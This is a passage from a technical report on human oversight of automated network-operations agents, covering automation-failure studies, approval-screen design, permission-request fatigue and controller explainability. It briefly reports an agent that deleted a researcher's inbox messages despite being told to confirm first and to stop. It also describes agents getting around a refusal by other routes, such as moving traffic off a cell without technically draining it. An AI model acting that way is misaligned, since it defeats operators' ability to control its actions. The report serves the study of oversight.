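However, the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and they came from overlapping teams. In one, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants had to keep certain values in a simulated system within limits. Two experiments are too few to establish a boundary between analysing and choosing for every kind of work, though they can suggest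 one. Endsley and Kaber found that automating execution did the harm, which also suggests that choosing isn't the only stage that matters.

The meta-analysis found no level up to which automation brought benefits without making operators perform worse when it failed, which gives little support to the idea that a middle level is safe. It recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. This is another reason to leave some of the daytime drains to engineers, since approving the agent's choice skips most of the work of choosing.

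### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) is the full report of Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with licensed nuclear operators. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation raised situation awareness but had no detectable effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

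Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They welcomed the use of expert participants and admitted that their own meta-analysis had few. But only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to reveal a real difference in failure performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning's argument depends on there being no difference. In their earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning answer doubts about sensitivity by noting that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory. This reasonably defends the methods but doesn't show how large an effect could have gone undetected with only eight crews.

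The type of failure is a more serious problem. The crews were using the procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, and the fault was a valve that failed to close, while the procedure system itself kept working. Wickens and colleagues point out that a tool that helps people manage faults may well improve their performance as long as it works.

The same distinction applies to a data centre. If a server breaks while the agent is working normally, a more capable agent should help the engineer. If the agent identifies the wrong cell as the cause, the engineer has to notice the mistake and work without its help. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is evidence about the first situation, which is probably more common, but the lumberjack effect concerns the second.

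Wickens and colleagues also dispute how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had operators judge which readings were important in the scenario. Wickens and colleagues argue that this partly measured general knowledge of the plant, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Kaber and Endsley used the usual alternative, pausing the simulation and asking for current values, which is a better test for someone about to take over.

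The experiment didn't measure routine performance either, so it couldn't compare ordinary running with failure, as a test of the lumberjack effect requires. The operators' ratings did fit the prediction, with more out-of-the-loop difficulties reported as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides list this as support for the lumberjack model. But according to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning discounted the ratings in the published paper because measured performance hadn't changed. Ratings can't show that performance suffered, but licensed operators' reports that they are losing track are a good reason to investigate further.

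Jamieson and Skraaning have other evidence. In an earlier procedure experiment, automation made routine work more efficient without affecting workload, awareness or how well participants performed when it failed, although the participants were mostly engineers working alone. Their slides also cite an experiment with air traffic controllers that found no effect on any measure. In a third study from their own laboratory, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. Experts searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable cases, but Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected drop in performance did not occur.

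They also tried to measure the level of automation in six realistic scenarios by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. This makes the lumberjack model hard to apply, because a team can't use the degree of automation to predict anything unless it can tell which of two real working arrangements is more automated.

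Wickens and colleagues make the stronger argument about this experiment, mainly because its automation never failed. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the trade-off hasn't been shown to hold for expert crews in realistic settings, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open. A team that runs a network should treat the trade-off as a risk to test for, since neither side's evidence predicts how its own engineers will perform.

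### Signallers and drivers

Railway signalling is closer to network control than most of the laboratory tasks, because signallers route traffic around faults and congestion. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers worked at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller intervened. At the highest level, a program set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each 30-minute run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

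The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

| Level of automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Increase | Performance over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Middle | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

Workload was lowest under high automation, even during the disruption, but it also rose most sharply there. A signaller who had been watching suddenly had to steer trains around the closed platform. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the rise came from the effort of catching up with the state of the traffic. An engineer called in by an agent to handle an incident would face a similar jump in workload, possibly just after waking up.

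Performance scores were best and most consistent with high automation, but the difference between the high and middle levels wasn't statistically significant. Two of the six signallers did better at the middle level. The simulator gave only one score for each run, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasted after the platform closed. The experiment also didn't measure situation awareness, and the routing program became less dependable during the disruption but never stopped working. The results support automation in a busy control room but don't settle the lumberjack dispute.

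Balfe and colleagues also recorded that signallers with high automation spent about six minutes in every fifteen sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. After the platform closed, they sat up and watched more actively. They also used "reminders", markers that block a route for safety, much more because these were an easy way to stop the program from making unwanted choices. Engineers might do the same by marking a healthy cell as under maintenance so that an agent leaves it alone. A rise in such workarounds would show that the engineers are still supervising but lack a proper way to direct the agent.

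There is much more data on partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Overall, drivers' mental workload was the same with and without the automation. Supervising can be work too, so a team shouldn't assume that an engineer who has stopped making changes has spare attention for a second service.

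Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. They also did slightly more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone, but that result came mainly from three simulator samples. Studies on real roads showed no significant difference.

The evidence on vigilance over time is less clear. In some of the studies, drivers' reactions to a test signal slowed more during automated than manual driving; one found the difference after 40 minutes. Others found the opposite pattern, and Vasta and Biondi draw no firm conclusion. These results support Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention less than might be expected, although a road usually offers more to look at than a quiet alarm screen.

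Vasta and Biondi left out studies only of drivers taking back control, so their figures don't measure how well drivers did so. Drivers may also have only seconds to react, while an engineer usually has minutes but may not have been watching. None of the experiments described here used a language-model agent. An agent that can explain its investigation might help an engineer catch up faster, but it might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

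### Why an average can hide the worst incident

Even when a team has good data from its own incidents, the average can mislead. Suppose a team handles 200 incidents after automating a function and resolves 199 of them three minutes faster than before, saving 597 minutes. In the remaining incident, the agent fails, the engineers struggle to work out what it has done, and the incident takes an hour longer than it would have before the automation. The team has still saved 537 minutes, or about 2.7 minutes per incident, so a monthly report would show a clear improvement.

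If each of the 199 ordinary incidents affected 1,000 users and the bad one affected 100,000, the automation spared users 597,000 minutes of disruption but caused 6 million. With these numbers, the automation does more harm than good once the bad incident affects about ten times as many users as an ordinary one. That is quite possible, since the incidents an agent can't handle are often the unusual ones that spread across several systems.

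A short trial would probably miss the problem. If it occurs in one incident in 200, a team that watches 50 incidents has a 78% chance of never seeing it. The team would need to watch about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Teams can't wait for that many real incidents to find out how their engineers cope, so they have to create some of the failures in drills.

### What a team can measure in its own control room

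Teams should first measure performance before the handover, because they can't recover the baseline afterwards. The same engineers can then repeat similar exercises under the new arrangement. Most teams are small, so it makes sense to compare each engineer with themselves and vary the order of the conditions, as Balfe and colleagues did. Individual results should stay visible, because if five engineers get faster and one gets lost, the average will hide the problem until that engineer is on call.

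| What to measure | How to measure it | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | In a drill, time the gap between the start of a fault and the engineer noticing it | The gap grows after the handover, or the engineer notices only when users complain |
| Recovery | Time the first correct action and record any wrong ones | Engineers act quickly but repeat the agent's mistake |
| Situation awareness | Pause the drill and ask which cells are drained, how much capacity is left and what the agent will do next | Engineers know which readings matter but not their current values |
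| Workload | Ask for a rating every two minutes, before and after the fault begins | Workload is low at first, then jumps sharply |
| Monitoring and intervention | Log when engineers open the agent's evidence, change its plan or block it | Engineers stop looking at the evidence, or rely on workarounds |
| Engineers' own view | Ask after each drill or incident whether they lost track, and when | More people report losing track, even if their times haven't changed |

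Drills should include more than one kind of failure, because the nuclear dispute shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. In one drill, a server could fail in a way the agent can't handle while the agent works normally. In another, the agent could stop without warning. In a third, it could recommend draining a healthy cell and give a plausible reason. An engineer might do well in the first two drills and still approve the drain in the third. The team should also record separately how each engineer handles their first unexpected failure, since after that they will be looking for the next one.

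The team can get more evidence by reviewing real incidents systematically. Jamieson and Skraaning's method for the reactor start-up is a useful model. They first looked for signs such as unusually poor performance or low awareness, then had experts pick out the probable cases, and examined those closely, with recordings, simulator logs and interviews to draw on. A software team could start with incidents where an engineer took unusually long to act or reversed the agent's action, then compare the logs with what the engineer remembers. Without that comparison, the team might blame the automation for a delay caused by a missing password.

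The team should compare these results with how long engineers have to correct a mistake. If the remaining cells overload ten minutes after a wrong drain and engineers take fifteen minutes to notice it in drills, saving three minutes on ordinary incidents doesn't make the arrangement acceptable. The team could let engineers make some of the choices again, or keep more spare capacity so that they have longer to act, and then repeat the drill.

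## Designing the operator's interface

If engineers take fifteen minutes to notice a wrong drain, they may be out of practice, or their screen may show the alert without showing the drain. The screen is usually easier to fix. An operator's interface has to take goals from people, show them what the system is doing and plans to do, and take their approvals and corrections. A design can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, an interface might display every step of an agent's reasoning but offer no way to correct the agent except a button that stops everything.

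### From a request to a network setting

Operators save time if they can state a goal in ordinary words, but software may misread them. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2021), in *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management*, built a prototype for campus networks that deals with this by putting a formal statement between the request and the network. If an operator types "Inspect traffic for the dorm", LUMI works through four steps:

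1. A neural network trained on labelled examples picks out the words that matter. It labels "inspect" as a request for a packet-inspection device and "dorm" as the target.
2. LUMI assembles the labels into a statement in Nile, a formal language that reads almost like English. The statement adds the inspection device for the endpoint "dorm".
3. LUMI shows the operator the statement and asks whether it is right.
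4. If the operator says yes, LUMI replaces "dorm" with the building's range of network addresses and compiles the statement into Merlin, a network programming language. Merlin then generates the rules for the switches.

The third step is meant to catch mistakes in the first. In one example, the operator asks LUMI to inspect traffic "for students in the dorms", and LUMI returns a statement that covers all students. The operator can see that the dorms are missing and explain that "dorms" is a location. LUMI then adds the corrected example to its training data and retrains. It asks for confirmation every time, however confident the model is. Jacobs and colleagues think this is reasonable to ask of operators because people can often read a sentence in a language they couldn't write.

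The researchers tested the labelling on 200 requests. They wrote 150 of these and took the other 50 from network policies published by US universities. After training on three quarters of the requests, the model labelled the rest with a precision of 0.992 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.969 (the share of the right labels that it found). On an emulated campus network with about 180 devices, compiling a statement took less than five milliseconds. Installing the rules took about a tenth of a second, or one second for requests that mixed several kinds of rule.

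Jacobs and colleagues also asked 26 people, including graduate students and campus network operators, to carry out five tasks with LUMI. Twenty-three of them completed at least four. The users confirmed 89.5% of the statements as first shown, corrected another 5.7% and failed to correct the remaining 4.8%. LUMI had trouble with time limits such as "from 4pm to 7pm". It also failed on "10GB maximum download per week" because it had learned only phrases like "10GB per week".

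A current language model would have little difficulty with either phrase, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The confirmation step is more relevant today, but the study barely tested it. Jacobs and colleagues took the high rate of confirmation as a sign that LUMI had usually understood the request. But users can also confirm a wrong statement, and the researchers never showed them wrong statements on purpose to see whether they would notice.

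### Why not just talk to the network?

Language models have made open conversation with a network possible. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes a system that lets people without networking expertise manage a network through conversation. Conversation also works well for asking questions. One LUMI user complained that much of network management is finding out what is happening, which LUMI couldn't help with.

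Changes are riskier. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop. The instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

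Software can enforce a formal statement and check it for gaps. Nile's grammar requires a target, so if an operator types "Please add a firewall", LUMI prompts the operator for a location. A compiler also turns the same statement into the same settings every time, whereas a language model may handle the same request differently on different days.

Software can also compare a new statement with those already in force. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2025) added such a check to LUMI in *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking*. Suppose the network already inspects the dorm's traffic, and an operator asks it to block UDP, a protocol that video calls often use, for the servers. These seemingly unrelated requests affect overlapping paths, so the block would also cut off the dorm's UDP traffic. The check looks for signs of conflict such as shared paths, overlapping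 times and opposite commands, then a classifier trained on 10,000 artificial pairs of statements determines whether to warn the operator.

The classifier scored 0.947 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when tested on 213 pairs of real policies, each pair from a single university. Only nine of those pairs conflicted, so the score depends on very few conflicts. The score fell to almost 0.8 on a larger set that also paired policies from different universities. Jacobs and colleagues accept that a check like this can't replace formal verification, which proves properties of the configuration instead of estimating them.

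A statement can also pass every check and still be wrong. If the students moved to a new building last summer and nobody updated LUMI's records, "dorm" will compile to the wrong addresses. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025) objects instead that LUMI extracts phrases from a request but leaves the core reasoning undone. The criticism is fair for access rules, where one rule can change the effect of others along the same path.

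A language model and a formal statement work well together because the model can hold the conversation and draft the statement for the operator to confirm. An engineer might tell an agent to "keep checkout errors down tonight without overloading anything". The statement would name the checkout service, an error limit of 0.5%, a load limit of 90% on each of five cells, the mitigations the agent may use and an expiry time of 6 a.m. If the service actually runs on six cells, the engineer has a chance to notice the mistake in the statement, whereas neither the engineer nor the agent would have questioned the word "anything" in conversation.

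### Showing what the automation is doing

Human-factors researchers call the second job transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common scheme with three levels. The first shows the system's goals and proposed action, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is. For the cell drain, the display might first show "drain cell C", then add that the errors began there at 19:02, and finally that the other cells will reach 92% of capacity, give or take two points.

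Most of this research uses simplified tasks, but Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when they could see what the low-level automation was doing. This automation included controllers, automatic protections and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. In the third, automation carried out procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but performance did not improve.

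Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers shouldn't assume the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent. The reason is unclear from the third experiment, which seems to have changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display. The problem may have been that operators had to look at a separate screen. It may also be that a display can explain a stuck valve with one symbol, whereas following a procedure means keeping track of a sequence of steps and the reasons for them.

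The sending-rate controller is closer to the first two experiments. If a connection stays at 40 megabits a second because it has hit a cap an engineer set last year, a small "held by cap" label could save an hour of looking for congestion. AI Operator is closer to the third experiment. Its step-by-step reasoning is useful to someone investigating afterwards, but an engineer who has just woken up needs a shorter display with the current state, the next action and the condition that would make the agent stop.

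Results from other settings are more encouraging. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and also improved situation awareness. It made people depend more on the automation too, which is good when the advice is right. But in some of the experiments that *Transparent Automated Advice* cites, people used the advice less accurately because transparency made them more inclined to agree with it.

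It's also hard to tell which information helps. All the experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* compared less transparent displays with more transparent ones that kept adding information. A team that copies the fullest display may therefore include information that doesn't help.

### What Google measured

Google's cuts of 10% and roughly 44% in time to mitigation are unusual because they come from real incidents. The 10% cut came from showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis in the incident tool they already used, with steps for checking it and links to the relevant logs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues measured its effect in an A/B test, which compares cases with and without a feature.

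An A/B test is the right method, because it guards against crediting the tool with an improvement that would have happened anyway. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many incidents the test covered, how they assigned incidents to each group or how uncertain the 10% figure is. They also don't report how often the hypothesis was wrong, or how long engineers spent pursuing wrong hypotheses.

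The 44% figure is for the single-screen tool, Investigation Dashboards, in which more than a hundred troubleshooting programs from different product teams check for symptoms in parallel. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what they compared the supported incidents with. If it was unsupported incidents, part of the difference may come from the kind of incident, since teams probably write troubleshooters for faults they already understand. If it was earlier incidents, other improvements since then may have contributed.

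The dashboards also let engineers launch a remedy from the same screen, so some of the 44% may come from acting faster rather than understanding faster. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report that automatic anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but more findings help only if engineers don't have to sort through them. The 10% is therefore the better estimate of what an extra piece of information can do, and the 44% is a reason to try dashboards without expecting the same result.

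### Why people approve without reading

Suppose an engineer receives 40 approval requests a day, each of which takes 30 seconds to read properly, and one in 500 is dangerous. The engineer would spend more than four hours reading for each dangerous request, and would meet one only about every 12 working days. In between, every click on "allow" turns out fine and lets the work continue. Even a diligent engineer could stop reading, because on ordinary days it seems like a waste of time.

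Many coding agents ask before running a command, so they have produced a lot of data on how people handle permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

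An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that classifier the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Engineers looking after their own service might well read more carefully, but they would have to do several times better than the testers for their approval to be a dependable check. The decline over a session is consistent with the arithmetic above. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, which can include cell drains.

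Fatigue is only part of the problem, since many approval requests give the user no useful information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't tell the user enough (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common requests, which ask about one command at a time, are also the least informative. Richer displays, such as a preview of the changed lines or an outline of the plan, mostly appear with rarer kinds of approval.

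Asking users for approval less often can weaken their oversight, as Yan's experiment shows. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or block each action. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked unwanted actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower.

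The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off most of the decisions. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them. Eighteen requests are too few to cause much fatigue. Perhaps having written the rules made people feel protected, but the experiment can't show why they approved more, because Yan compared whole designs. Whatever the reason, a team that cuts its approval requests shouldn't assume that its engineers will read the remaining ones more carefully.

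### Approving actions, approving plans, or watching

Requiring a person to approve each action gives them the most chances to stop a mistake but the least context for spotting one. It suits rare actions that are hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific computing jobs, shows one way to limit approval requests. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. Writes elsewhere need approval because an agent could otherwise change its own settings and alter its permissions. An incident agent could likewise read anything it needs and ask only before moving traffic.

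With plan approval, the person makes one decision about the whole job. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people engage with plans. It doesn't necessarily mean they catch more dangers, because a user may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach. A plan for a failing cell might be to drain it, wait five minutes, roll back the latest release if errors continue elsewhere, and restore traffic after 30 minutes without errors. An engineer reading this can notice that the rollback should come first, which they couldn't do if they saw only the drain. They can also see that the plan restores traffic.

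A plan can become outdated after the engineer approves it. If another cell fails in the third minute, the approved plan was made for a situation that no longer exists. The plan should therefore state what would cancel the approval, such as any remaining cell exceeding 90% of capacity.

The third option is to let the agent act while someone watches and can interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this as they gain experience. New users let the company's coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

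Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The first conclusion is plausible but not certain. Experienced users may give the agent harder work that needs more correction, and people who have stopped approving each action have more opportunities to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and review it before release.

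Live traffic has no such pause. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, and a load balancer can move a cell's traffic in less. If the agent moves everything at once, being able to interrupt it is of very little use. If it moves a tenth of the traffic each minute, an engineer who notices a mistake after three minutes can stop it with most of the traffic still in place. Watching works for actions that are slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to reverse, provided somebody has time to watch. Night-time drains below the load limit are slow enough if the agent makes them gradually, but it is doubtful that anyone will have time to watch them at four in the morning.

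An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Anthropic found that its agent did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches. Choosing an approach is a better use of an engineer's attention than approving the next command, as long as the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns that the agent may not always stop at the right moments.

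### Two approval screens for the same drain

Suppose that at 19:10, five equal cells are each running at 74% of capacity and cell C is returning errors. The load is above the 72% limit for automatic drains, so the agent has to ask the operator before draining the cell. A poor approval screen shows the command to drain cell C for the checkout service, followed by three buttons: "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow".

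The engineer opens the error graph, sees that cell C is failing, checks that the command names cell C and clicks "Allow". Everything the engineer checked is correct, but the other four cells then rise to 92.5%, above the team's limit of 90%, at the busiest time of the day. "Always allow" would be worse, because the permission would apply every evening.

A better screen for the same request might contain the following.

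| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Take cell C off the load balancer's list for the checkout service. No other service changes. |
| Dry-run result at 19:10 | Cells A, B, D and E rise from 74% to 92.5% of capacity. The limit is 90%. |
| Evidence | Errors on C rose from almost none to 6% at 19:02. The other cells have almost none. A new release reached C, and only C, at 18:58. Each statement links to its graph or log. |
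| Still unknown | Whether the release caused the errors. |
| Alternatives | Move half of C's traffic: the other cells rise to about 83%, and about half the errors remain. Roll back the release on C: this takes about 12 minutes and adds no load elsewhere. |
| Way to undo | Put C back on the list. Its traffic returns within three minutes. |
| If nobody answers | Nothing changes, about 1.2% of all requests keep failing, and the system calls a second engineer at 19:15. |

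An engineer with this screen would probably move half the traffic and start the rollback. The poor screen offered no way to do either, so an engineer who spotted the capacity problem could only have refused and started from scratch. The buttons should name the actions ("Move half of C's traffic", "Roll back C", "Drain C above the limit"), and none should be preselected.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives operators in an electricity grid's control room evidence for and against several options. It is meant to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the machine by avoiding a single recommendation that people can only accept or reject. Comparing options also keeps the engineer involved in the choice, and the experiments on automation failures suggest that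 this involvement is worth preserving.

The dry-run figures and the exact change should come from the control program that will carry out the drain, not from the language model's description of it. Otherwise, if the model misinterprets the incident, the engineer will be judging the model by evidence it wrote itself. The screen can include the model's hypothesis about the release if it is labelled as a hypothesis. The figures go out of date, so the approval should lapse after a couple of minutes or if the load rises noticeably.

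The interface should handle refusals as carefully as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents usually look for another route after a refusal. That helps if the person objected only to one command, but it can also defeat the purpose of the refusal. For example, an engineer might refuse to drain cell C because a colleague is collecting evidence on it and needs its traffic to stay there. The agent could then reduce C's share of traffic to zero without technically draining it. The screen should therefore distinguish "don't drain C now" from "don't move traffic off C by any method", with a box for the reason.

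This much detail is not suitable for every request. If the team showed the full screen for each harmless night-time drain, engineers would soon learn to skip it too. It is still uncertain whether the full screen improves decisions even when the team saves it for difficult cases. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends previews of an action's effects and ways to undo it. But it leaves as a hypothesis for others to test whether previews lead to better decisions or only more confident ones. A team can test this in drills by giving engineers both screens and including some drains they should refuse.

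## Explaining a learned controller in operators' terms

A good approval screen explains a cell drain with error graphs and dry-run figures that an engineer can check. A learned controller is harder to explain because its rule is thousands or millions of numbers set during training, none of which means anything to an engineer. If the sending-rate controller halves a connection's rate although the link looks clear, the engineer will want to know why it did so and when it will be wrong again.

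Before a handover, an account of how the controller behaves in general matters more than an explanation of any one decision. A team can tolerate an occasional puzzling decision if it knows which conditions lead to harmful ones.

### Lists of important inputs

Many explanation tools list the inputs that most influenced a decision. LIME (2016) makes small changes to one set of inputs, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both work with many kinds of model, but operators often learn very little from a list of inputs.

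*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming. A streaming service splits each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several qualities, and a controller picks the quality of the next chunk to send. The paper compares two moments with similar histories, in which download times had fluctuated while the viewer's buffer (video downloaded but not yet played) stayed constant. The controller picked medium quality at one moment and high quality at the other.

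LIME produced much the same list for both qualities at both moments: recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer. An operator could have guessed that a streaming controller uses download times. The operator can't tell from the list why the controller preferred medium quality, or what was different about the second moment.

Operators also think in patterns that no single input captures. For example, "the network is volatile" describes how several measurements have moved over the last ten chunks, but the controller receives each of those measurements as a separate number. LIME and SHAP also explain only one decision or a small group at a time, so what they show about the whole controller depends on which decisions someone chose to look at.

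### Trustee: copying the controller with a decision tree

One way to describe a whole controller is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate it and then read the surrogate. Decision trees are a common choice because they consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the delay above 40 milliseconds?". A method called Trepan extracted trees from neural networks in the 1990s. In 2020, Metis applied the idea to networking by turning controllers trained by trial and error into trees. These trees could be very large, and Metis pruned them without regard to each rule's role in the explanation.

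Trustee followed in 2022. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it to work with any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions. (Jacobs also led the work on LUMI.) Trustee takes the trained model and a dataset, normally the one used in training. With the settings the researchers suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

1. It runs the data through the model and records the model's answers. The tree learns from these instead of the correct answers, because it has to copy the model's mistakes too.
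2. It draws a random 30% of the data and fits a tree to part of that sample.
3. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, it adds the case to the data again with the model's answer, so that later trees get more practice on it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that matches the model most closely.
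5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that handle the most cases.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times and selects the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against a tree whose shape results from an unusual sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped this step and ran Trustee 50 times on one attack detector, a few of the trees agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

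Trustee then writes a trust report, which shows the tree and the share of cases on each branch. The report helps an expert look for three warning signs. A tiny tree may mean that the model has found a shortcut. If retraining the model without its most important inputs barely lowers its accuracy, the data may be full of accidental clues. Input values that look unlike live traffic suggest that the model will fail outside the laboratory. Someone who knows the network still has to decide whether each sign is a real problem.

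One of the models they examined was a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The network reads 784 bytes from each session, yet Trustee's tree matched all the network's decisions on the test data using only three checks, each of a single byte.

The first question was whether byte 49 had a value of 17 or less. In the training data, the ordinary traffic began with Ethernet headers, but about 90% of the VPN recordings had none. In those recordings, byte 49 therefore identified the transport protocol, with 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the others, it was part of a network card's address and could have almost any value. The neural network had learned to distinguish two recording formats, which would be useless on a live network that records all its traffic in the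 same format.

A second case shows how a tree can help predict when a model will be wrong. A detector trained on a public dataset recognised every test example of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. The tree separated these attacks by the size of the server's largest reply. When the researchers removed that input, the timing of the replies worked almost as well. They checked the recordings and found the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed it, and the detector missed them all.

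*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, January 2025) reports on nine networking models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. All nine had near-perfect test scores, but the researchers judged that none could be relied on in a new setting. They traced every failure to how the training data had been collected, generated or represented. Their survey was informal and covered only models they could reproduce, so its failure rate can't be generalized to the whole field, but it is a good reason to distrust a near-perfect score on data from the same source as the training data. Researchers have since built Trustee into a training process that uses its findings to decide what new data to collect.

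Finding no warning signs doesn't show that a model is safe, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge. Trustee's pruning is a particular concern for a handover. It keeps the branches that handle the most cases, on the grounds that the rest often reflect quirks of the training data. That makes sense for finding a shortcut that affects thousands of decisions. But a branch for a link that fails during the evening peak would handle very few cases, and Trustee might remove it even though it is the one an operator most needs to see. A team can keep more branches, but the tree then takes longer to read.

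### CrystalBox: comparing what each choice would lead to

CrystalBox explains why a controller chose one action over another by forecasting the consequences of both. It applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a score called the reward. In video streaming, the reward usually adds points for picture quality and subtracts them for changes in quality and for stalling, when playback stops because the buffer is empty.

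The forecast uses a standard quantity written Q(s, a). This is the total future reward to expect if the controller takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. Since the reward is a sum of named parts, Q is too:

Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_change(s, a) + Q_stalling(s, a)

Each part adds up one kind of reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the stalling penalties for the next chunk and the ones after it, then Q_stalling is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a 10-point penalty three chunks after the next one counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3 points.

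The table applies this to two moments like those LIME couldn't distinguish. The numbers are invented but follow the pattern Patel and colleagues found.

| Moment and choice | Quality | Quality change | Stalling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment, medium quality (chosen) | 42 | −2 | −1 | 39 |
| First moment, high quality | 50 | −5 | −15 | 30 |
| Second moment, medium quality | 42 | −2 | −1 | 39 |
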